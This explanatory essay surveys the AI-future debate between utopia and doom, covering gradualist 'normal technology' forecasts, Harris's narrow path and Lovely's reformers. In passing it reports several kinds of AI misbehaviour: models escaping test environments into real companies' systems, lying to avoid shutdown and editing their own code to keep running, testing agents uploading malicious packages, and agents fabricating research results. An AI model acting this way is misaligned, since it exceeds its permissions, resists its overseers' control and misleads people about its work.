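# Between Utopia and Doom: The Argument That AI's Future Is Still a Choice

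## What it means to say AI will bring neither utopia nor doom

The middle position in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) is that AI's future is neither a guaranteed utopia of abundance for everybody nor a likely catastrophe ending in human extinction, and that policies short of halting AI development can shape it. Computer scientists, campaigners and journalists hold this position, but they disagree about much else. Some expect AI to change society slowly, much as electricity did. Others think AI could turn out extremely well or extremely badly, depending on decisions people have yet to make.

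In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace the visions of both AI utopia and AI doom to the science fiction of the 1990s, above all to Vernor Vinge's idea of the "Singularity". This was the moment when AI would pass rapidly from human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Humanity would then either be destroyed by machines with their own goals or live like gods with machines as servants.

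### The two poles

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), by the venture capitalist and Netscape co-founder Marc Andreessen, represents the hopeful pole. He writes that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources and better technology. Because populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, he argues, only technology can keep growth going forever. He expects AI to speed up technological progress because more intelligence helps with every other problem. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and he calls the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He calls his view accelerationism, which in the AI debate means that developers should build AI as fast as possible because its benefits outweigh its dangers. He imagines goods becoming as cheap as pencils and a population of 50 billion or more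 spreading to other planets. His argument that any delay causes deaths holds only if building AI quickly causes few deaths itself, which people at the other pole deny.

Their case reached a mass audience through a handful of social media posts in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He expected that there would soon be superhuman systems that could hack anything and acquire their own power and resources. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence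 and is not clearly on track to find one. A third Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that nobody can check, but it is not an outlier. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, compares it with a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts. The typical machine learning researcher surveyed gave a 5% chance to extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced AI. Critics suspect the companies of hype meant to raise their valuations or to invite rules that favor the firms already in the lead, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon gave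 up his equity to leave, which makes promoting the company an unlikely motive. The fear is probably sincere, but it could still be mistaken.

What AI can do in late 2026 gives some support to predictions of both utopia and doom. The strongest systems, known as frontier models, work as agents, which means they take a goal and carry out a long series of steps on a computer by themselves. On September 8, OpenAI briefed reporters on a mathematical breakthrough by one of its models, and Nolan reports that the company was already training a significantly more powerful one. In tests of their hacking skills, models from several developers broke out of the test environment and into the systems of real companies, though nobody had asked them to. AI is still weak at open-ended work. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a growing gap between tasks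 with easily checked answers and tasks without them, and reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. Most users see little of either extreme. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) contrasts the average manager, who uses AI as a cleverer search engine and for help with emails, with the AI lab employee, who works with new models weeks before the public sees them.

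### One phrase, two meanings

Hardly anyone at either extreme accepts the label. Andreessen professes belief in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and near the end of his manifesto he quotes the physicist David Deutsch to the effect that the future is open. Meyer (2023) calls the manifesto utopian anyway, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Coxon told Axios that the word "doom" is "kind of silly". Since an accelerationist and a man who fears extinction within the decade can both disown the extremes, the phrase "neither utopia nor doom" means little until its user explains it. People use it in two senses.

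In one sense, the claim is a forecast that both extremes are unlikely and something more ordinary will happen. This is the gradualist view, which expects slow change because people and organisations adapt slowly. Its main statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect transformative effects to take decades, describe what they regard as the median outcome, and hold that people can keep control of AI without drastic policy or technical breakthroughs. Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, offered a more casual version in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, published two weeks after Coxon's posts. He reasons that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have other AIs to fight back with.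 He worries more about humans who turn AI on each other. His first reason is much weaker than an argument from how long organisations take to adopt new tools, because it is a guess about the motives of a machine nobody has built.

In the other sense, which is the steering view, the phrase means that very good and very bad outcomes are both possible and that which one we get depends on deliberate choices. *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), an edited TED talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris, describes two ways to fail. If companies and governments spread AI's power to everyone without matching responsibility, the result will probably be chaos, with floods of fakes, fraud and easier attacks on infrastructure. If they lock that power up in a few trusted hands, the result will probably be dystopia, with wealth and surveillance concentrated beyond anyone's control. Harris calls the present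 course "insane" and argues that the good outcome lies on a narrow path between these two failures.

The first sense of the phrase is somewhat reassuring, but the second is cause for alarm. They also lead to different advice. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, whereas Harris thinks the current path is unacceptable.

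The disagreement is partly about what counts as "unlikely". Someone who puts the chance of extinction at a little over 10%, as Hubinger does, also thinks it probably won't happen. A description of the median outcome doesn't contradict him, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they haven't tried to put probabilities on theirs. But people leave a building without waiting for a fire to be more likely than not, so how reassuring the forecast is depends on how small the chance of the worst outcomes is. A critic writing as oliviahelens suspects, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, that the gradualist essay is popular mainly because people wish it were true, which may be so but doesn't affect whether the forecast is right.

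### The four premises

Taken as an argument about what to do, the middle position has four premises:

1. More than one outcome is reachable.
2. Which outcome comes about depends on choices that are still open.
3. Existing actors, meaning today's companies, governments and international bodies, can make those choices despite competition.
4. Measures short of a halt are enough.

The first claim is that the outcome is contingent, meaning it could have been different if earlier events or choices had been different. Determinism is the opposite claim, that the outcome will be the same whatever happens along the way, just as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. Middlebury's *Technological Determinism* splits the theory into two ideas, that technology develops along a path beyond the influence of culture or politics, and that it then organises society around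 its own further development. A person can hold either idea without the other. Kapoor and colleagues use the term for something close to the second, the belief that superintelligence would overcome every legal and organisational obstacle to its effects. They find that belief among many AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics.

*Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026) gives a rough picture of the range by sorting ten futures according to a few questions, such as whether AI becomes superintelligent and whether anyone solves alignment. In one of them, AI stays a complement to human work and most people are fine. In another, it never reaches superintelligence but takes over almost all jobs, so people live on capital or welfare and can no longer rise by learning a skill. This second future is bad but isn't doom, and people who debate only utopia and doom can easily overlook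 it. The list shows which futures a person can imagine, though, and physics or economics may already have ruled some of them out.

The second premise concerns when choices are made. Path dependence is a process in which early events change which later outcomes are likely or affordable. The order of letters on an English keyboard dates from a typewriter of the 1870s. Typists learned it, manufacturers kept supplying what typists knew, and phones now use it too, though whether another layout would be better is still disputed. Lock-in is the state in which no one is willing to bear the expense of leaving an established path. More than half of the world's railway track has the width that George Stephenson carried over from coal tramways in the 1820s. Spain, Russia and India run trains on wider track, so nothing physical forced the choice, but a country that wanted to switch would have to relay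 its lines and replace or refit its trains. Path dependence therefore both supports and limits the middle position, because it gives early decisions about AI much more influence than late ones. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Jeff de Kleijn and Antoine Fourmont-Fingal therefore call for democratic oversight of AI before today's defaults become hard to change. They note that four companies already accounted for most large-scale model development in 2025.

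The third premise is the most open to challenge. In a race, each developer speeds up or cuts safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls the companies' situation a trap. Everyone involved appears to believe that the risk is real, but nobody believes they can stop alone, because stopping gives the lead to whoever worries least. The way out would be coordinated restraint, in which several rivals hold back together by agreement, law or shared expectation. A shop that closes on Sundays by itself loses customers to the shop next door, but if the law closes both, neither loses customers to the other.

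Harris responds to the AI race by distinguishing "inevitable" from "difficult". People who call an outcome inevitable believe no choice could prevent it, so they stop looking for alternatives. Calling it difficult to prevent admits the obstacles but leaves room to act. He asks whether the laws of physics would still make AI arrive in the present way if no one on Earth wanted that. They would not, but this shows only that physics isn't the cause, which is less than he needs to show. Rivals in a race can all dislike an outcome that they could prevent together, and still have no better move alone. "Difficult" is the right word only if they have some way to get from separate decisions to a joint one, and Harris cites the nuclear test ban and the treaty that protects the ozone layer as cases where governments found one.

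A researcher who is sure that others will build the technology anyway has a reason to help build it, and helping makes the belief more likely to come true. Coxon closes his posts by asking colleagues whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". A joint decision is also hard to reach. After Coxon resigned, a *New York Times* editorial argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". In *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*, Mudd objects that this skips the hardest step, because people must grasp a danger before they will make sacrifices to curb it. She draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who wrote after Hiroshima of a "Promethean gap" between what humans can make and what they can imagine. Loss of control over a superintelligence has no image comparable to the mushroom cloud of nuclear war.

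People who hold the halt view reject the fourth premise. They think development of the most capable AI must stop under an enforced agreement until someone can make it safe. The boundary between the views is less clear than their names suggest. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development, which falls short of a halt. Coxon is optimistic about agreements on pace between American companies, but he also says preventing a global race may take a temporary ban on improving what models can do, which would be a temporary halt.

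Defenders of the steering view need all four premises, including a strong version of the first, in which very good and very bad outcomes are both within reach. Opponents who hold the inevitability view reject the second and third premises, because they think physical constraints and competition determine which technologies people build, whatever anyone decides. Advocates of a halt reject only the fourth. They depend on the third more than anyone else does, because a worldwide stop requires more of rivals than any milder measure.

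Gradualists need the first two premises only in a modest version, in which policy affects how widely people share the gains and how well society copes with accidents and misuse. If change takes decades, governments can regulate AI roughly as they have regulated earlier technologies, without first persuading every rival to hold back, and the fourth premise needs almost no separate defense. But this argument depends almost entirely on the forecast of slow change. If AI develops faster than institutions can adapt, gradualists would have to defend the same demanding premises as everyone else who hopes to steer it.

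## The forecast that AI will change society gradually

The gradualist view depends on a forecast about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that AI is "normal technology". They describe today's AI as a tool, predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future and take decades to transform the economy, and prescribe treating it as people have treated other powerful tools. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. They expect effects that nobody can foresee, and they want institutions that can react quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) granted in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the word "normal" may have led some readers to think they considered AI's effects predictable.

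### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor split the progress of a technology into stages that move at different speeds. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption spreads. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review recent work, a new version of a language model is an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when many law firms adopt the tool.

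The argument relies least on delays in invention. The cost of computing power slows invention, and so does researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas, which led the field to neglect neural networks, the basis of today's AI, for decades. But Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast methods improve, because a method has no effect on the economy until somebody builds a product with it and other people use that product.

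Building a dependable product takes longer when mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, since losing a practice game does no harm. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions, and those drives produced better data for improving the software. That cycle took more than two decades because safety limits how many unproven cars a company can put on the road. Much of an organisation's knowledge is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the learning in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

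Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work. Factory owners who switched to electric power gained little at first, and the benefits barely showed in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor saw signs of the same lag in AI. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

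This is also why they distrust exam scores as a guide to AI's effects. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests the recall and application of legal knowledge. Preparing a court filing takes judgment and has no single right answer. Automating that work would change the profession far more than automating the exam, but AI's progress on it is much harder to measure.

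### The sepsis alarm

One of their examples is a model that warns hospital staff when a patient seems to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to catch early. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of American hospitals use, sells the model and put its accuracy at 76% to 83%. Researchers then checked it against the records of 38,455 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Their results, shown below, come from an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures.

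| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| Patients without sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |

The model missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. The alerts still carried some information, because 12% of the patients who set one off had sepsis, against 6.6% of all patients. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model ranked patients correctly by risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

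A later study suggested why the model had seemed better than it was. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than a coin toss when researchers gave it only data from before patients received any tests or treatment. The model had probably been picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Those signs predict the illness well in old records, but a warning doesn't help a doctor who already suspects it. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Each hospital therefore has to test the model itself rather than rely on a test done elsewhere, and Narayanan and Kapoor say this kind of local learning takes time.

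But the case also counts against their forecast, because high stakes slow adoption only if somebody checks the product and has the power to refuse it. Some 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted the tool since 2017, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. The Food and Drug Administration did not have to review it first, and no formal system monitored how it performed across sites. The Michigan study did not appear until 2021, so for about four years a poor product spread without a credible outside test through a field where errors can kill.

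### Why slow change favors resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's harms, like its benefits, come mainly from its use. Each use belongs to an industry that already has its own regulators and safety habits, and slow adoption gives them time to adjust. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend a policy of resilience, the capacity of a system to deal with harm. A resilient society limits damage wherever it arises, without knowing in advance who will cause it. The main alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands. Governments could do this through licences, export controls on chips, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

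They illustrate the difference with phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails to trick people into giving up passwords. An AI model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or fraud. A model strict enough to refuse every suspicious request would also refuse many honest ones. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training catch the fraud regardless of who or what wrote the message.

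In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their forecast about jobs but not their views on safety. Thompson thinks AI's dangers justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. Kapoor and Narayanan call a measure extraordinary if it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that such measures would be hard to enforce. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the techniques for building AI are widely known, and public models trail the best ones by a few months at most. They think each failure to control AI would tempt governments to add more controls, perhaps on what researchers may publish. They note that the American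 government once restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

Most of the resilience program doesn't depend on the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the policies into four groups and expect three of them to help whatever AI turns out to be. These three include early warning systems, duties to report accidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. oliviahelens, who rejects the essay as a whole, accepts that its conclusions about resilience may still hold. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the fourth group, which includes releasing open models and having several regulators compete, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Anyone who doubts the forecast therefore has a reason to accept the first three groups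 and refuse the fourth, although restrictions would be hard to enforce whether or not the forecast is right.

Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls "societal resilience". Governments have done much less, and Kapoor and Narayanan call their record underwhelming. Resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which they consider weak points of the American federal government, while restricting a company may take only an order from the president. Their program avoids extraordinary powers, but it depends on the government legislating, funding and coordinating better than it does now.

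### What the authors grant in 2026

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), and restated their position. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and so speeds up its own development. The 2025 essay covered that idea in a few sentences and described a gradual rise in automation as more likely. Measuring progress toward recursive self-improvement is now the first item on their research agenda.

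Kapoor and colleagues still hold that people and organisations, more than AI's abilities, set the pace of change. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. People who want to protect existing institutions take that delay as final, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. They also have little patience with resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

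This creates a tension in their position, because they want to reduce the institutional slowness that gives society time to adapt. They could reply that they want to remove needless delays and keep useful checks, but in practice the same rule often creates both.

Narayanan has also narrowed the forecast. In 2025 the argument was meant to hold however fast AI methods improved. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine learning researchers in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct unless and until recursive self-improvement or something like it causes a sudden break with the past. He still holds that no milestone a company reaches in the lab will suddenly put everyone out of work, but several companies are trying to bring about the condition under which the wider framework would fail.

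### How the forecast fares against 2026

Software should be the easiest place to see rapid change, because programmers adopted AI early and a new program needs no factory. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that AI excelled at self-contained coding problems, but that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure and seemed modest. A year later oliviahelens reported that some companies write very little code by hand, and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had written about 90% of its own code. That is fast adoption, but the share of code written by AI doesn't measure how much more useful software people get. The delay may now come from other steps, such as reviewing code, deciding what to build and finding users.

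Consumers also took up AI quickly. By late 2025, about three years after its release, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor responded to such figures by arguing for counting hours of use rather than users, since trying a free chatbot costs far less than buying an early personal computer did. That's reasonable, but their figures for hours date from 2024, so anyone who cites light use as evidence of gradual change now needs newer ones.

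The spread of AI into serious work is harder for them to explain. In 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as a key indicator to watch. *The deployment has already happened*, a newsletter for clinicians, reports from a 2026 roundup by Becker's Hospital Review that one American hospital group, CommonSpirit Health, runs about 250 AI tools, and that another, Banner Health, has given a chatbot to 55,000 employees. Some of the tools in the roundup write up consultation notes, which is less risky than diagnosis. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, conclude that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. If they are right, caution isn't slowing adoption in critical infrastructure, one of the areas where the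 gradualist forecast most depends on it.

The evidence on automating AI research is mixed, and it matters most because of Narayanan's condition. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists parts of the work that AI can already do: software engineering, creating datasets and searching for better scores on a predefined measure. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly at tasks where success is easy to check.

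AI systems have done much worse on whole research projects. Kapoor's group gave an AI system the research questions from two papers that people had submitted to a leading machine learning conference, with six days and $3,000 worth of computing for each question. The papers' authors graded the results two out of six and one out of six, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a news story from *Nature*. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early, reviewed its own work too leniently and left much of its time and computing unused. Some experts thought tighter controls on the system would fix part of this, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than the one the system used.

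Other tests had similar results. Owen and Bye asked frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine frontier agents write 135 follow-up papers on research directions from scientists at American national laboratories. No paper met all of the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because the agents claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the record.

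These failures don't contradict AI's success at smaller pieces of research. A small task usually comes with a set goal, while a whole project requires someone to decide what is worth trying and when to give up. Gradualists expect this kind of judgment to improve much more slowly than the ability to carry out instructions. The tests so far support them, but the results apply only to the models tested. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their own tests regularly as models improve.

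### Whether electricity is the right comparison

oliviahelens objects to the comparison with electricity. Slow adoption tells us about institutions, the critic writes, and nothing about the thing they are adopting. Earlier technologies gave people better tools for acting on their thoughts, whereas AI does some of the thinking, so even a slow transition could end somewhere entirely new. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept much of this. If a hospital takes ten years to reorganise, its patients wait ten years whatever the tool is, and the essay makes no forecast for the world beyond the one it describes. A bigger problem for them would be AI that does the reorganising. Nobody could ask an electric motor to redesign the factory around it, but a company can ask an AI agent to rewrite its procedures and train its staff. How much that would shorten the delay is unknown.

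A related dispute is whether AI will outclass people. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people with AI to help them. The critic oliviahelens replies that this makes the claim true by definition, because it credits every improvement in AI to the human side. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to a computer in 1997, spent years arguing that a person and a computer together would beat the computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor treat chess as an exception because it rewards speed. The critic's counterexample is predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed wasn't the obstacle. Human methods had stalled at about 40% accuracy, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%.

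The counterexample is a good one, but Narayanan and Kapoor have another argument that doesn't require people to be better than AI at the task. An auditor can catch a trader's fraud without being as good at trading. Similarly, limits on what a system can access, automatic shut-offs and independent monitoring can restrain a system more skilled than its supervisors. This works only if the system can't deceive the people and programs monitoring it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem, and oliviahelens doubts that it can be solved.

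Two of the essay's predictions are specific enough to check. The first is that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events. According to oliviahelens, language models already forecast better than the typical member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. That makes the prediction doubtful, although matching the best forecasters isn't the same as outperforming them. The second is that AI won't be meaningfully better than people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. On this, oliviahelens cites a study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, usually out-argued human debaters. The study doesn't test the prediction, because changing your mind in a debate doesn't harm your interests.

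oliviahelens also attacks the claim that businesses will avoid poorly controlled AI because it makes too many errors. Laboratories racing one another may accept the errors in exchange for speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where carelessness proved expensive. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise lost its licence, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead. But a car crash happens in public and its cause is fairly easy to trace. Customers and licensing authorities can punish a company for what its product does on the road, and they see much less of what happens before release.

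### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Criminals can use an AI model without retraining a workforce or persuading a regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and base their view of misuse instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they have helped defenders more because defenders have fuller access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to favor defenders too, but not smoothly, and they say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. These services have months to prepare if public models are only months behind the best ones.

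For oliviahelens, the most concrete catastrophic risk is an engineered disease, which requires only that AI make the science easier for a human attacker. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that an attacker would still need materials, specialised equipment and practical skill, and that governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous supplies. These are good reasons to think such an attack is difficult, but none of them depends on slow diffusion. Resilience also helps less once an attack succeeds, because a pandemic can't be reversed the way a bank can refund a fraud.

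Slow diffusion also doesn't prevent harm that begins inside the company that builds the AI. In May 2026, OpenAI's testing agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public registry where programmers download ready-made code. *Independent Researchers Trace OpenAI's Agents to a May Attack* (Linford, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not disclosed this when independent researchers traced the packages to it. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that a system must be shown to work in less critical settings before anyone trusts it with important decisions, but in this case the testing itself caused the harm.

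A company that uses AI to do AI research is the inventor, the product developer and the customer. It has no outside buyer to persuade, and its staff already know the technology. Most of the delays in the gradualist account are therefore shortest in the AI industry, the one industry where speed could invalidate the forecast. Some critics accept the rest of that account. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. Lifland granted that diffusion might plausibly take decades.

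That leaves open what happens before diffusion begins. Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency rules for developers and protection for whistleblowers, which would help outsiders learn about a dangerous project. Stopping one would require some authority over the developer, which slow adoption by everyone else doesn't provide.

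## The claim that a good outcome is possible but has to be chosen

People who hold the steering view think a good outcome has to be chosen. They want authority over developers because they don't trust slow adoption to keep AI safe. Some focus on how fast AI advances and who controls it. Others care more about the kind of AI that companies build, since the same research could produce a program that helps a radiologist read more scans or one that does the radiologist's job.

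### The narrow path

Harris, who is mainly concerned with pace and control, begins his TED talk by separating the "possible" from the "probable" in social media. It was possible that everybody would have a voice, but companies made money by holding people's attention, so their products would probably reward endless scrolling and political division. Harris had warned about this in 2017. He recalls that people first doubted the harm and then, as evidence came in, called it the inevitable result of connecting people online. He instead blames design choices that the companies could have made differently. He therefore judges where AI is heading by looking at its developers' incentives.

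AI companies have an enormous incentive to build advanced AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likens it to a country of geniuses in a data center. Harris borrows the comparison and pictures a million Nobel-level minds working around the clock for less than the minimum wage, whereas the Manhattan Project had about 50 such scientists for some five years. Companies that believe they can build this will put up with lawsuits, job losses and accidents to be first.

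He then considers who would hold this power. Under a policy he calls "Let It Rip", developers publish their models, governments deregulate, and any 16-year-old can download the latest system. He argues that this leads to chaos, and that the opposite policy, "Lock It Down", leads to dystopia because only a few trusted companies or agencies may run the latest system. He complains that supporters of each policy avoid discussing how it could fail. His narrow path would match power with responsibility "at every level".

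He doesn't spell out what that would mean at each level, but one of his proposals, product liability, offers an example. If a company must pay for the harm its product does, selling to ten times as many people exposes it to roughly ten times the claims, so its responsibility grows with its power. Liability works less well for the worst cases, such as a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

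Harris points out that his argument so far assumes people can control AI. He doubts that they can, and cites models that lied when told they would be shut down, cheated at games they were losing and tried to change their own code to run longer. This is a bigger problem for the narrow path than he admits, because spreading power and concentrating it are both ways of dividing it among people, and neither helps if nobody can control the systems. Addressing that danger requires changing the race itself.

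Harris blames the race largely on the self-fulfilling belief that AI is inevitable. He hopes to counter that belief with what he calls clarity, a shared recognition that the present path is unacceptable. For this recognition to be shared, people also have to know that others have reached it. If the heads of two companies both think they are moving too fast, but each believes the other is happy with the pace, neither will propose slowing down because each expects a refusal. If both speak publicly, each learns that the other might agree. Harris concludes that once everyone knows that everyone knows the path is insane, it becomes rational to look for another one together, even before anyone knows what it is. This follows only if each rival would rather slow down with the others than win the race.

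Harris's first step is to make the risks widely known. To prevent chaos, he would restrict manipulative AI companions for children and introduce product liability. To prevent dystopia, he would campaign against mass surveillance and protect whistleblowers. These measures are easy to start because a country can take them without a rival's consent. But they would barely affect the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and Harris presents them only as a beginning. He concedes that AI is much harder to restrain than the technologies in his examples of past success, such as the nuclear test ban, but adds that "we haven't even really tried".

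### Lovely's reformers

In his 2026 book *Obsolete*, the journalist Garrison Lovely puts more of the blame on money and power. He describes AGI as a new kind of machine that produces labor itself instead of a product or service. Unlike a loom, which still needs weavers, such a machine might need no workers. OpenAI's charter supports this description by defining AGI as a system that outperforms humans "at most economically valuable work". In Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), the reviewer Christopher Webb writes that owners would be free of one of the last constraints on capital, its dependence on workers.

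Lovely sorts the debate into three camps. Worriers think AGI is possible and will probably be catastrophic. Accelerationists agree that it is possible and want it as soon as they can get it. Critics doubt that it is possible and dismiss much of the talk about it as hype. Emily Bender, a linguist he counts among the critics, helped popularise the description of language models as "stochastic parrots", programs that string likely words together without understanding them. The camps overlap. Worriers and critics both want to restrain the industry, while critics and accelerationists both object to basing policy on hypothetical disasters.

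Lovely belongs to a fourth camp, which he calls the reformers. They take AI's potential as seriously as the worriers do, but they expect the remedy to come from politics more than from engineering. In their view, competition, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both the harms AI does now and the catastrophes it might cause later. Companies rush out products they don't understand, which could lead to a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide or a superintelligence that escapes control.

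This argument is useful for building a coalition, since people who disagree about extinction can support the same laws. But the same measure won't always fix harms that share a cause. An age limit on chatbots does nothing about a dangerous system that a company uses only in its own laboratory, and a limit on training new models doesn't protect a teenager talking to an existing one. Reformers would need measures that act on the shared causes, such as holding companies responsible for what their systems do before and after release.

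Lovely (2026), in *Freeze AI!*, looks to the nuclear freeze campaign for a way to win such measures. In 1980 the defense analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigns had mostly opposed single weapons or asked one side to act alone, and she expected a simple demand on both sides to be far more popular. That same year, 59% of voters in three Massachusetts districts that Ronald Reagan carried approved a freeze proposition. A little over two years after Forsberg's proposal, about a million people marched for a freeze in New York.

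Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, criticizes the use of that movement as a model for opposing AGI. He quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the original freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". A freeze that binds both sides avoids the usual objection to restraint, that one side gives up its weapons while the other keeps building. But the marchers in New York could pressure Washington but not Moscow, and an American movement against AGI would have the same difficulty with Beijing.

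The freeze also puts Lovely close to the halt view, though he wants to halt only AGI and steer the rest of AI. He would stop the attempt to build machines that replace people and redirect the same methods to scientific work like AlphaFold's protein predictions. A writer for the Hoover Institution treats Lovely and Amodei as prophets at opposite extremes, rather than placing Lovely in the middle, and says that AI's fate will depend on the uses people design for it.

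### Whether AI assists workers or replaces them

In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) made an earlier, economic version of Lovely's complaint about the purpose of AI. They argue that the leading companies have chosen the wrong goal, which is to build systems that match and then surpass people at their own work, and that operate without them. Much of the evidence comes from earlier research that Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, did with Pascual Restrepo.

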